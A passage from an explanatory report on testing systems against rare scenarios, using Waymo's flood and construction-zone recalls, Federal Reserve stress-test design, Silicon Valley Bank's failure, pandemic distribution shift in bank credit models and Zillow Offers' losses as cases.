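A tester who checks only whether the car detects the water or slows down will record 100 passes. Requiring the car to stop reduces that to 90, which still looks fairly good. The tester has to separate the results by speed to see clearly that the car failed every run on the faster road. A tester who lists floods and fast roads as separate items can also miss the problem, which is why some coverage measures count combinations of conditions.

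The recall report contains nothing about earlier flood tests, so it does not show whether Waymo had tested floods on faster roads before April. Waymo may never have tested that combination, or it may have simulated the water poorly. It may also have run the right scenario but counted slowing down as a pass, in which case a more realistic simulator would not have helped.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

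Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it added weather-related controls and changed its maps to keep all affected cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

Engineers can narrow the domain quickly, even before they know the cause of a failure. This lowers the risk by reducing exposure, but doesn't change the probability of failure in each encounter. If the new limits keep cars away from nine in ten flooded fast roads, the risk from such roads falls by 90%. A car that reaches one of the remaining roads will still slow down and drive on.

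Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) places the April incident in San Antonio and reports that a Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. The new limits had not kept that car out of the water, though the software may have failed in a different way than in San Antonio. Engadget does not give the Atlanta street's speed limit. In May, Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

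On 18 November a storm brought 2.31 inches of rain to central San Francisco, nearly the city's average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it paused service shortly after 11 a.m. According to the mayor, at least five Waymos got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff took half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

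In April, a Waymo kept driving when it should have stopped. In San Francisco, some cars stopped but blocked other traffic. A good flood test therefore has to check where the car stops and whether it can then get out of the way.

Waymo resumed service the next morning and paused it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the next storm. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," it wrote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

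Rain forecasts don't fully predict when roads will flood. By the time of the second pause, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, but unusually high tides could flood low-lying roads even without rain, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. A rule based only on rain would leave the cars on those roads. Such a rule needs its own test, counting both the floods it misses and the safe days on which it keeps cars off the road.

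Cars that avoid floods record fewer of them, so their developers have to rely more on generated floods and have less real data to check those against.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events. In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo found that in the May events the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

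Waymo does not name the other hazards. In a hypothetical case, a car might avoid a stopped vehicle by steering into the nearest free space, which is behind a row of cones. The same car could pass one test with a stopped vehicle on an open freeway and another with a construction zone and no other traffic. A tester would find the failure only by putting both hazards in one scenario, or by running an adversarial search that can combine them.

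This time the remedy included new software. Between 16 and 29 June Waymo updated all its driverless cars to recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on a later Waymo filing, eight more Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November that year. They had failed to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a construction zone on 9 November. None of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury.

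On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the state's driverless cars, barred Waymo from all Californian freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency also pointed to a Waymo that had tried to pass highway patrol cars while they were slowing traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets as well, and on 19 November it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still developing a remedy when it filed.

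Thirteen events before the June update and 11 after it do not show whether the software improved, because the cars may have passed more closures in one period than in the other.

Two other recalls concern cars that responded correctly at first. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo changed the software, but most of the violations that led NHTSA to reexamine the problem happened after that change, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, drove on and hit another vehicle. In both situations, the car would have passed a test that ended as soon as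 it stopped.

### Waymo's crash record

All these failures happened in a fleet with a low crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* how IIHS estimated that Waymo's crash rate is 68% lower than human drivers'. They read accounts of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For Waymos without a human driver, they found 25 clear cases and 39 doubtful ones, and counted both. Without the doubtful cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate.

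| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Waymo's crash rate is still 67% lower than the human average of 3.84 when each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's miles there. The weighting is needed because Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. The Austin figure is very uncertain, because two crashes are compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

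The types of crash also support the favourable result. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, although the 95% range for this figure includes no difference. Waymos were hit from behind in 13 of their 64 crashes, so a designer has good reason to be careful about stopping in a fast lane.

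David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that "on a limited scale" these cars are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

The study also provides little evidence about the failures of 2026. Its data stop in December 2024 and exclude freeways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a human at the wheel. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads.

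More recent data might not reveal the flood problem either. Suppose one mile in a million is on a flooded high-speed road, and a Waymo crashes once in ten such miles. In 50 million miles, this would add five crashes to the 64. The overall rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.38 per million miles, still 66% below the human rate, even though the cars would be extremely dangerous on flooded roads. A car that enters a flood or a construction zone without hitting anything does not affect the crash rate.

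### Why one fleet's failures come in clusters

Twelve of the 13 events in the June recall happened on two dates. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse others that pass it. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, and when one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right.

Two imaginary fleets each pass 1,000 freeway closures, with ten cars at every closure. In the first fleet, each car has an independent 1% chance of entering the closed lane, so about 100 cars do, spread over about 96 closures. In the second fleet, the software misreads 1% of closures, and all ten cars enter the closed lane at each of them. The average failure rate is the same, but the second fleet's roughly 100 failures all happen at about ten closures, where workers face one car after another.

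The second fleet is harder to test. If a tester picks ten closures and runs ten cars through each, the chance of seeing no failure is 37% for the first fleet and 90% for the second. If the tester picks 100 closures and runs one car through each, it is 37% for both fleets.

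## Choosing a severe recession for banks: the Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank failures also come in clusters, because a recession hits all of a country's lenders at once. Finance developed its methods for choosing extreme scenarios in bank stress testing, and they apply to any model of losses, including machine-learning models. In a stress test, the tester calculates how much capital a bank would lose in a scenario such as a deep recession. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it is the most the bank can lose and still repay everyone.

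### Historical, hypothetical and reverse stress tests

In a historical stress test, the tester takes the changes in share prices, house prices and interest rates from a past crisis, such as that of 2007–2009, and applies them to the bank's current holdings. Nobody can dismiss such a scenario as impossible, but it leaves out anything that has not happened yet. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives an example involving the bonds of US states and cities. In March and April 2020, the extra interest that investors demanded on these bonds changed by an amount that earlier testers would have considered unprecedented.

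In a hypothetical stress test, the tester invents the values. This lets the test include new kinds of crisis, but the tester has to keep the values consistent with one another. For example, a scenario in which unemployment doubles while house prices soar is of little use.

A reverse stress test starts with a bank's failure, such as its capital falling below the legal minimum, and works back to conditions that could cause it, much as COSTER works back from a car crash. The tester does not have to guess which conditions would endanger the bank, but still has to judge whether the conditions found could happen. Banks increasingly use reverse tests to compare climate change with their other vulnerabilities, according to SLR Consulting's *Climate scenarios*.

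### How the Federal Reserve builds a recession

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, must run stress tests under a law Congress passed after the 2007–2009 crisis. In 2026 it tested 32 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets. The main test uses the "severely adverse" scenario, which gives values for 28 variables in each of 13 quarters. In this report's terms, it is a concrete scenario with 364 parameters. The Fed feeds these values into 21 models, along with data on each bank's loans and investments, to project the bank's capital over nine quarters.

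The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. A bank's capital ratio is its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The Fed takes the largest fall in this ratio under the scenario and adds four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio drops from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends come to 0.6% of those assets, it needs a buffer of 3.6% on top of the 4.5% minimum. A harsher scenario therefore costs banks money even if no recession follows.

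The table shows the main US values in the 2026 scenario and how the Fed set them.

| Variable | End of 2025 | Worst point, or lowest for interest rates | How the Fed set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% | At least 10% in current conditions |
| House prices | | Down 30% | Larger fall when prices are high relative to incomes |
| Share prices | | Down 58% | Larger fall after a rise |
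| Commercial property prices | | Down 39% | Choice from a range of 30% to 45% |
| Extra yield on BBB-rated company bonds | 1.0 point | 5.7 points | Choice from a range |
| Economic output | | Down 4.6% | Economic model |
| Inflation | 2.8% | 1.0% | Economic model |
| 3-month Treasury rate | 3.7% | 0.1% | Economic model |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 4.1% | 2.3% | Guide informed by past recessions |

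The Fed decides on unemployment first. Its rules for unemployment, house prices and share prices make the scenario harsher when the economy is strong. Unemployment has to reach 10% whether it starts at 4% or 7%, so it rises less when the economy is already weak. Without such rules, the test could force banks to raise capital in a recession, and they might do so by cutting lending.

Where a rule allowed a range of values, the Fed mostly chose values near the upper third. It chose a 39% fall in commercial property prices, though it could have chosen 45%.

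An economic model then derives several other values from unemployment. As people lose their jobs, output falls. Weak demand pushes inflation down, and the model assumes that the central bank responds by lowering interest rates. A tester who starts with this kind of recession will therefore nearly always get falling rates. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defends this "recession approach" on the grounds that US recessions since the Second World War have typically brought lower inflation and interest rates.

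The choice of model also affects how severe the scenario is. In its June results, the Federal Reserve (2026) shows that unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but output fell by 7.8% in the first and only 4.6% in the second. The Fed attributes the difference to its new model and to different starting conditions.

The scenario is hypothetical, but it draws heavily on a single crisis, that of 2007–2009. The ten-year yield falls by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in that crisis, and the Fed also based the changes in foreign economies on it.

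The banks came through the 2026 test comfortably. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% after $708 billion of losses, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. The results did not change any bank's buffer because the Fed had voted to keep existing buffers until 2027, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026) explains.

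### A separate shock for trading banks

The Fed adds a "global market shock" for the eight of the 32 banks that have large trading businesses. This is a sudden change in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and other market values. The Fed applied the 2026 shock to the positions these banks held on 17 October 2025 and counted the losses in the first quarter of the scenario.

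The 2026 shock resembles the oil crisis of the 1970s. Investors expect high inflation and a recession together, so bond yields and commodity prices rise while shares fall. In the 2025 shock, yields and commodity prices fell.

In the 2026 test, interest rates fall in the recession and rise in the market shock. This is inconsistent if both describe the same future, but it covers more possibilities than a single path would. But the other 24 banks, which did not face the market shock, were tested only on falling rates.

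### Finding the greatest plausible loss

Testers usually look for scenarios that are "severe yet plausible". *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) calls a scenario severe if it is expected to worsen the test result, and plausible if its probability is more than negligible. These definitions leave open how extreme a scenario should be. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) proposed defining a region of plausible scenarios and systematically searching it for the one with the greatest loss.

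Let x be a list of changes in risk factors, such as interest rates and loan defaults, measured from their expected values. In the simplest case the loss is a weighted sum, w'x, where the weights w describe how much the bank loses when each factor rises by one unit. The covariance matrix S records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The distance of a scenario from what the tester expects is

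$$d(x) = \sqrt{x'S^{-1}x}$$

With a single factor, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. With several factors, d is smaller for combinations that tend to occur together and larger for unusual ones. The tester chooses a limit k and looks for the greatest loss among scenarios with d no larger than k. The answer is

$$\text{greatest loss} = k\sqrt{w'Sw}, \qquad x^* = \frac{k\,Sw}{\sqrt{w'Sw}}$$

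where x* is the scenario that produces it. Since w'Sw is the variance of the loss, its square root is the standard deviation of the loss, and the worst plausible loss is k of these. No other scenario within the limit can do more damage, because w'x is never larger than d(x) multiplied by that standard deviation.

For example, suppose a bank loses one unit for each unit rise in interest rates and one for each unit rise in defaults, so w = (1, 1). Both factors have a variance of 1, and the tester sets k = 3. If rates tend to fall when defaults rise, as in recent US recessions, the correlation might be −0.5. The variance of the loss is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the greatest plausible loss is 3, which occurs when both factors rise by 1.5.

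If rates and defaults tend to rise together, as they may when inflation is high, the correlation might be +0.5. The variance of the loss is then 3, and the greatest plausible loss is 3 × √3, or about 5.2, which occurs when both factors rise by 2.6.

Now suppose the tester has estimated the correlation as −0.5 and someone suggests the second scenario. Under that correlation its distance is 5.2, well beyond the limit of 3, so the test would exclude it as implausible. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a scenario beyond distance d is

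$$P = e^{-d^2/2}$$

This is about 1 in 90 for a distance of 3, but 1 in 730,000 for a distance of 5.2. The same pair of changes can therefore seem a serious possibility or practically impossible depending on the correlation, which the tester has to estimate from a handful of recessions. A careful tester would repeat the search with several correlations, including some that the recent record does not support.

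The same formula gives a simple reverse stress test. If the bank fails at a loss of 4, the distance to the nearest failure is 4 divided by the standard deviation of the loss. That distance is 4 when the correlation is −0.5 and 2.3 when it is +0.5. Adaptive stress testing solves a similar problem when it is used to search for the most likely way for two aircraft to collide.

Some earlier testers defined the plausible region by its total probability, such as 99%. With two normally distributed factors, that region extends to a distance of 3.0, but with ten it extends to 4.8. Adding eight factors that don't affect the bank would therefore raise its worst loss by almost 60%. Breuer and colleagues avoided this by fixing the distance instead of the probability.

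The other problem arises when a tester chooses values for only some of the factors. Breuer and colleagues show that the most plausible choice is to set the rest to their expected values given the ones already chosen. If interest rates rise by 2 in the example and the correlation is −0.5, defaults should fall by 1, which keeps the distance at 2. Leaving defaults unchanged raises the distance to 2.3, even though it may seem more neutral. The Fed does something similar when it fixes unemployment and derives output, inflation and short-term rates from it.

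A single worst scenario can miss other things that might go wrong. Archer and Selmi's *Extremely (un)likely* describes a later method that generates several equally likely and equally harmful scenarios.

If a bank predicts its loan losses with a neural network, the loss is no longer a weighted sum, so the formula for the greatest loss does not apply. The tester can still search by computer for the worst scenario within the same distance, but the network may be unreliable in such a scenario because its training data contain few similar examples.

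### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a Californian bank that served technology start-ups. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money from investors and deposited it. SVB put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds when interest rates were close to zero.

From March 2022 the Fed raised interest rates quickly to fight inflation, and within a year its main rate was above 4.5%. Older bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones at higher rates. A bond's percentage loss is roughly the rise in its yield multiplied by its duration, a measure in years of how long its payments take to arrive.

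A hypothetical bank has $16 billion of capital and $110 billion of bonds with a duration of six years. If yields rise by three percentage points, the bonds lose about 18% of their value, or $20 billion, which is more than all of the bank's capital. If yields fall by two points, they gain about $13 billion. A stress test with falling rates would therefore show a gain on bonds that could ruin the bank if rates rose.

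SVB recorded most of its bonds at their original cost, which accounting rules allow for bonds a bank intends to hold until they mature. At the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on these bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's capital. A bank can survive such losses if its depositors stay, because the bonds eventually repay in full. But SVB's customers were spending their deposits, and most of the money was in accounts above the $250,000 limit for deposit insurance.

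On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of the bonds SVB still held, and the withdrawals would have forced it to sell them before they could recover.

### Whether a stress test would have caught it

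SVB had not yet taken the Fed's test. Its first was due in 2024, because banks of its size generally take part only every other year and newly eligible banks had time to prepare.

The rate paths in recent scenarios would not have exposed the problem either. The severely adverse scenarios for 2021, 2022 and 2023 all combined a recession with very low or falling interest rates. In 2023 the Fed added a trial market shock with rising rates, but only for the trading positions of the largest banks. It had tested rising rates more widely in 2015, in a milder "adverse" scenario. A 2018 law removed the requirement for the milder scenario and reduced testing for medium-sized banks.

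Even a scenario with rising rates might not have reproduced SVB's failure. The Fed's models assume that a bank's balance sheet stays the same throughout the test, to make sure that the bank can keep lending in a recession. Under that assumption, depositors do not withdraw their money, so the bank never has to sell bonds at a loss to pay them. The scenario would also have needed heavy withdrawals. Similarly, a driving test that includes floods but never on fast roads could miss failures that occur only when the two are combined.

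Supervisors had other ways to find the problem. Paul Kupiec (2023), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told a Senate committee that SVB's danger was obvious from the financial reports it filed with regulators. In his view, nobody needed a stress test to see that the bank was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. He had the benefit of hindsight, but an examiner could have done the same simple calculation months earlier.

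In a review published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) called SVB's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". It concluded that SVB's managers had failed to handle basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, and that the Fed's own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. According to Kitco (2023), the supervisors had discussed a review of SVB's interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before then. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* reports that the Fed's inspector general later agreed that examiners should have looked closely at how rising rates would affect SVB's bonds.

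SVB also ran its own stress tests and failed the ones for liquidity, which measure whether a bank can find enough cash when customers withdraw money. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed's finding that managers responded by changing the assumptions used to measure the risks, so that the risks looked smaller, instead of fully dealing with them. Managers also guarded against falling interest rates and removed hedges, which are investments meant to offset losses.

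Scenario choice was therefore a weakness, but probably not the main reason SVB failed. SVB was not yet in the Fed's stress test, so changing the test's rate path would not have helped. The failed liquidity tests and the delayed review are stronger evidence against the managers and supervisors, who had warnings and did too little about them.

There is more disagreement about how much the 2018 law contributed. The Fed's review lists it among the causes because it led to lighter supervision. Kupiec argues that the law had nothing to do with the failure, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, attributes the failure to inflation and the Fed's own rate increases instead. The law did delay SVB's first test, but an earlier test would have had to include rising rates to help, and even that might not have been enough.

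### Publishing the models and scenarios

Carmakers know NHTSA's braking tests years in advance, but until recently banks knew much less about the Fed's stress tests. The Fed published each year's scenario by 15 February but based the test on banks' holdings as of the previous 31 December, and it only partly described its models. The largest banks had long wanted more openness, and plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit complained that the secret models led to volatile and sometimes unfair results (Hintze, 2026).

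In late 2025 the Fed published full documentation of its models, including the equations, and invited comments on the models and the 2026 scenarios. It also proposed to do this every year. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes the proposed timetable. The Fed would publish model documents by 15 May and draft scenarios by 15 October, allow at least 30 days for comments, and publish a final version by 15 February.

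The Fed's board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian report, describes two other changes. Each trading bank will now face two market shocks a year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the greater loss. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's results over two years if the bank was tested in both.

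Using two market shocks makes the test harder to prepare for, especially if interest rates rise in one and fall in the other. But the shocks still apply only to banks with large trading businesses, which SVB did not have.

The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Simple averaging would do this if the swings were random. With results x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three successive years, the average changes by

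$$\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}-\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}=\frac{x_3-x_1}{2}$$

from the second year to the third. If the yearly results are independent and equally variable, a typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. But if a bank has really become riskier, averaging also delays the response. A bank whose result rises from 3% to 5% and stays there would have a buffer of only 4% in the first year.

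### The case for openness and the risk of gaming

The Fed gives several reasons for publishing its models. Outsiders can find errors in them, banks can plan better if they know how a new line of business will affect their requirements, and investors can judge a bank's risks more accurately. The first reason is particularly strong, because an error in one model affects every bank in the test, and only people who can see the equations are likely to find it.

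GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics worry banks will adjust their balance sheets to suit the test. Suppose the Fed's model predicts that loans of type A will lose 10% in a recession and loans of type B 6%, but the true losses would be 10% and 12%. A bank with $50 billion in each has a predicted loss of $8 billion and a true loss of $11 billion. If the bank can see the model, it has a reason to move everything into type B, which would lower its predicted loss to $6 billion but raise its true loss to $12 billion.

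If type B loans need less capital, they will look more profitable, and a bank will favour them in its ordinary planning even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Other banks can read the same equations and may buy the same loans. An error in the model could then lead many banks to make the same bad investment, and they would all suffer in the same recession.

Secrecy does not fully prevent this. Banks see their results every year and can work out roughly which assets the Fed treats leniently, and large banks can afford more staff for this work than small ones. Publishing the equations makes such estimates easier and far more accurate.

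Michael Barr, the governor who led the SVB review, opposed the final changes, arguing that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the country relying on one that lacks credibility, according to TNOnline. The Fed says its new rules should produce scenarios about as severe as before, on average over a business cycle. After the comment period, it left the severity of the 2026 recession largely unchanged but reduced the market shocks for some mortgage bonds and commodities. One year is too short to show whether repeated comments from banks will gradually make the test easier.

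For the 2026 test, banks saw the draft scenario in October 2025, more than two months before the Fed measured their holdings. The Fed proposed to move the measurement date to 30 September, mainly to make room for the comment period. The change would also stop banks from rearranging most of their holdings after they see the draft. Banks could still prepare for the models and the general rules, which change little from year to year.

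As a compromise, the Federal Reserve could publish its models and the range of possible scenarios, but choose the scenario at random after the measurement date. Banks would then have to prepare for the whole range. Their requirements would also be harder to predict, which was their complaint before.

This would work only if the range included the right dangers. Under the Fed's published guides, long-term interest rates fall in the main recession, although the Fed can add other risks it considers important. A bank without a large trading business can therefore expect a big bet on long-term bonds, like SVB's, to usually look safer in the Fed's recession than it would if rates rose.

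## Lending and house-price models in the pandemic

A bank needs a model to turn the unemployment and house-price figures in a recession scenario into expected losses. A machine-learning model does this using patterns from past loans, such as how income and payment history relate to default (failure to repay). In 2020 the pandemic created conditions that were missing from the data on those loans.

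### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Seventeen British and nine foreign banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets, took part voluntarily. Nine of the 26 banks (about 35%) said their models were performing worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, 2020). Only two (8%) reported an improvement (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, 2021).

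Bholat and colleagues think the likely reasons were rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce their payments. Banks had to recalibrate both their machine learning models and their traditional ones, adjusting the predictions to fit the new conditions. Even so, half of the banks considered machine learning more important than before, and some used it to process applications for government-backed loans.

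The survey is weak evidence of how badly the models did. Banks assessed themselves and reported only whether an effect was small or large. The question covered all their machine-learning applications, so a bank's answer may have been about fraud detection or customer service instead of lending.

August 2020 was also too early to judge many credit models. Lenders commonly consider a loan in default after 90 days of missed payments. A borrower who began a six-month payment pause in March and never resumed paying would not have reached that point until around the end of the year. Banks could already see that their data looked strange, but for many loans they could not yet know whether their models' predictions were wrong.

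### How a familiar input came to mean something else

In an ordinary recession, people lose income, miss payments and eventually default. British policy in 2020 interrupted this sequence. The government paid most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, so many people kept up their payments without working. Lenders also granted payment holidays and generally did not record them as missed payments. A borrower in serious financial trouble could therefore have a clean credit record.

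The pandemic also changed what a business loan indicated about a firm. Previously, a firm with a recent bank loan had usually passed a lender's checks. Under the Bounce Back Loan scheme, the government guaranteed 100% of each loan and lenders did not assess whether the borrower could repay. The scheme had received more than 1.6 million applications by October 2020.

Distribution shift can affect a model's inputs, the relation between inputs and outcome, or both. If x stands for what a lender knows about a borrower and y for whether the borrower defaults, then

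$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Bholat and colleagues conclude that the pandemic caused both data drift and concept drift. Data drift usually means a change in P(x), the mix of borrowers. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance that a borrower with given characteristics defaults.

The first case is a change in the inputs. A bank has 10,000 borrowers, 500 of whom have lost income. Borrowers who have lost income default 10% of the time and the others 2%, so the bank should expect 50 + 190 = 240 defaults. If 2,000 borrowers lose income and nothing else changes, it should expect 200 + 160 = 360. A model that predicted the right default rate for each group is still right. The tester can estimate its performance in the new conditions by giving more weight to borrowers in the old data who had lost income, as in importance sampling. This works only if the old data include enough of them.

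Suppose the relation between missed payments and default changes. A model predicts that 20% of borrowers with a missed payment on record will default, compared with 1% of those without. Of the 500 borrowers who would normally miss a payment, 400 take a payment holiday instead, which only postpones their difficulties.

| | Before | With payment holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a missed payment on record | 500 | 100 |
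| Borrowers with a clean record | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Defaults the model predicts | 195 | 119 |
| Defaults that happen | 195 | 195 |
| Default rate among clean records | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The model now misses 76 defaults. A bank that monitored only the model's inputs would see the share of borrowers with missed payments fall from 5% to 1%, and might conclude that its customers had become safer. Reweighting the old data can't correct the error, because no borrower with a clean record in those data was on a payment holiday. The bank needs either new data on which borrowers default or a new input that records who has taken a holiday.

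Wage support causes the opposite error. If 2,000 borrowers lose income and wage support cuts their default rate from 10% to 3%, only 60 will default, while a model that assumes the old rate will predict 200. The two errors could largely cancel in a bank's total losses, even while the model led the bank to reject safe borrowers and accept risky ones.

### What Zillow tried to predict

In 2018, the US property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. To make an offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. In an earnings call on 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) said it had tested this idea on historical data and in many simulations. Its target was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

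That target may be achievable even if estimates for individual homes are much less accurate, because their errors tend to cancel. The median error of Zillow's public estimate of home values was 7.26% for homes that were not for sale, according to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021. If errors on individual homes are independent and have a standard deviation of 11%, the average error over 3,000 homes has a standard deviation of only 0.2%. But a company that overestimates price growth across the whole market by six points will overpay by about six points on every home, so buying more homes does not reduce the average error.

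US house prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, the largest annual increase in the Case-Shiller index's history, as Carlson (2021) notes in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*. According to Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, the company's forecasts at first lagged behind this growth. In the second half of the year, prices kept rising but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid more for homes than it could expect to sell them for.

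Zillow's return per home fell from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. At that year's average selling price of $387,600, those figures equal a gain of about $22,000 and an expected loss of $19,000 to $27,000.

A very simple model can produce the same pattern. Suppose it assumes that prices will grow as much in the next six months as in the last six. If actual growth in three successive half-years is 3%, 10% and 3%, the forecast is seven points too low in the second, which gives the buyer an unexpected profit, and seven points too high in the third. The buyer then loses about as much, even though prices never fall. Tests of such a business should therefore include sudden slowdowns as well as crashes, which are rarer.

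### The losses and the decision to close

The gain in the second quarter was a warning, because it was almost three times Zillow's own limit. But the error was profitable, and Zillow had decided after a good first quarter to buy faster. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* show that its stock of homes grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. Zillow could measure the error in a forecast only when it sold the home, and by then it had bought many more homes on similar forecasts.

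For the third quarter, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, roughly 7.5% of what it had spent on them. On 2 November the board decided to close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of Zillow's staff. Write-downs for the whole year came to $408 million, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax. The remaining homes sold faster and at smaller losses than Zillow had feared, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022), though Zillow still lost about $25,000 on the average home before interest.

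Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but he thought it would be naive to assume that such events would not happen again. Zillow needed to become much larger to make steady profits, so it modeled the larger business with the volatility it had just experienced. It found a high likelihood that the business would put the whole company at risk at some point. This was effectively a stress test, and Zillow would have benefited from running it before it bought the homes. Barton also believed that Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets, so their failure was not his only reason for closing the business.

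### Other explanations for the loss

Zillow's annual report attributes the write-down to "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than the company expected to sell them for. Investors suing the company dispute that account. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), an order that lets the investors sue as a group, summarises their claims. They allege that Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month, fell behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up. As part of the project, they claim, managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%.

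These are allegations, and the trial will not begin until September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. If they are true and most offers were raised by 7%, which is about the size of the loss, Zillow could have lost this much even with a nearly accurate algorithm. But "as much as" 7% may describe only a few homes. The best way to find out would be to compare the algorithm's original forecast for each home with the eventual sale price.

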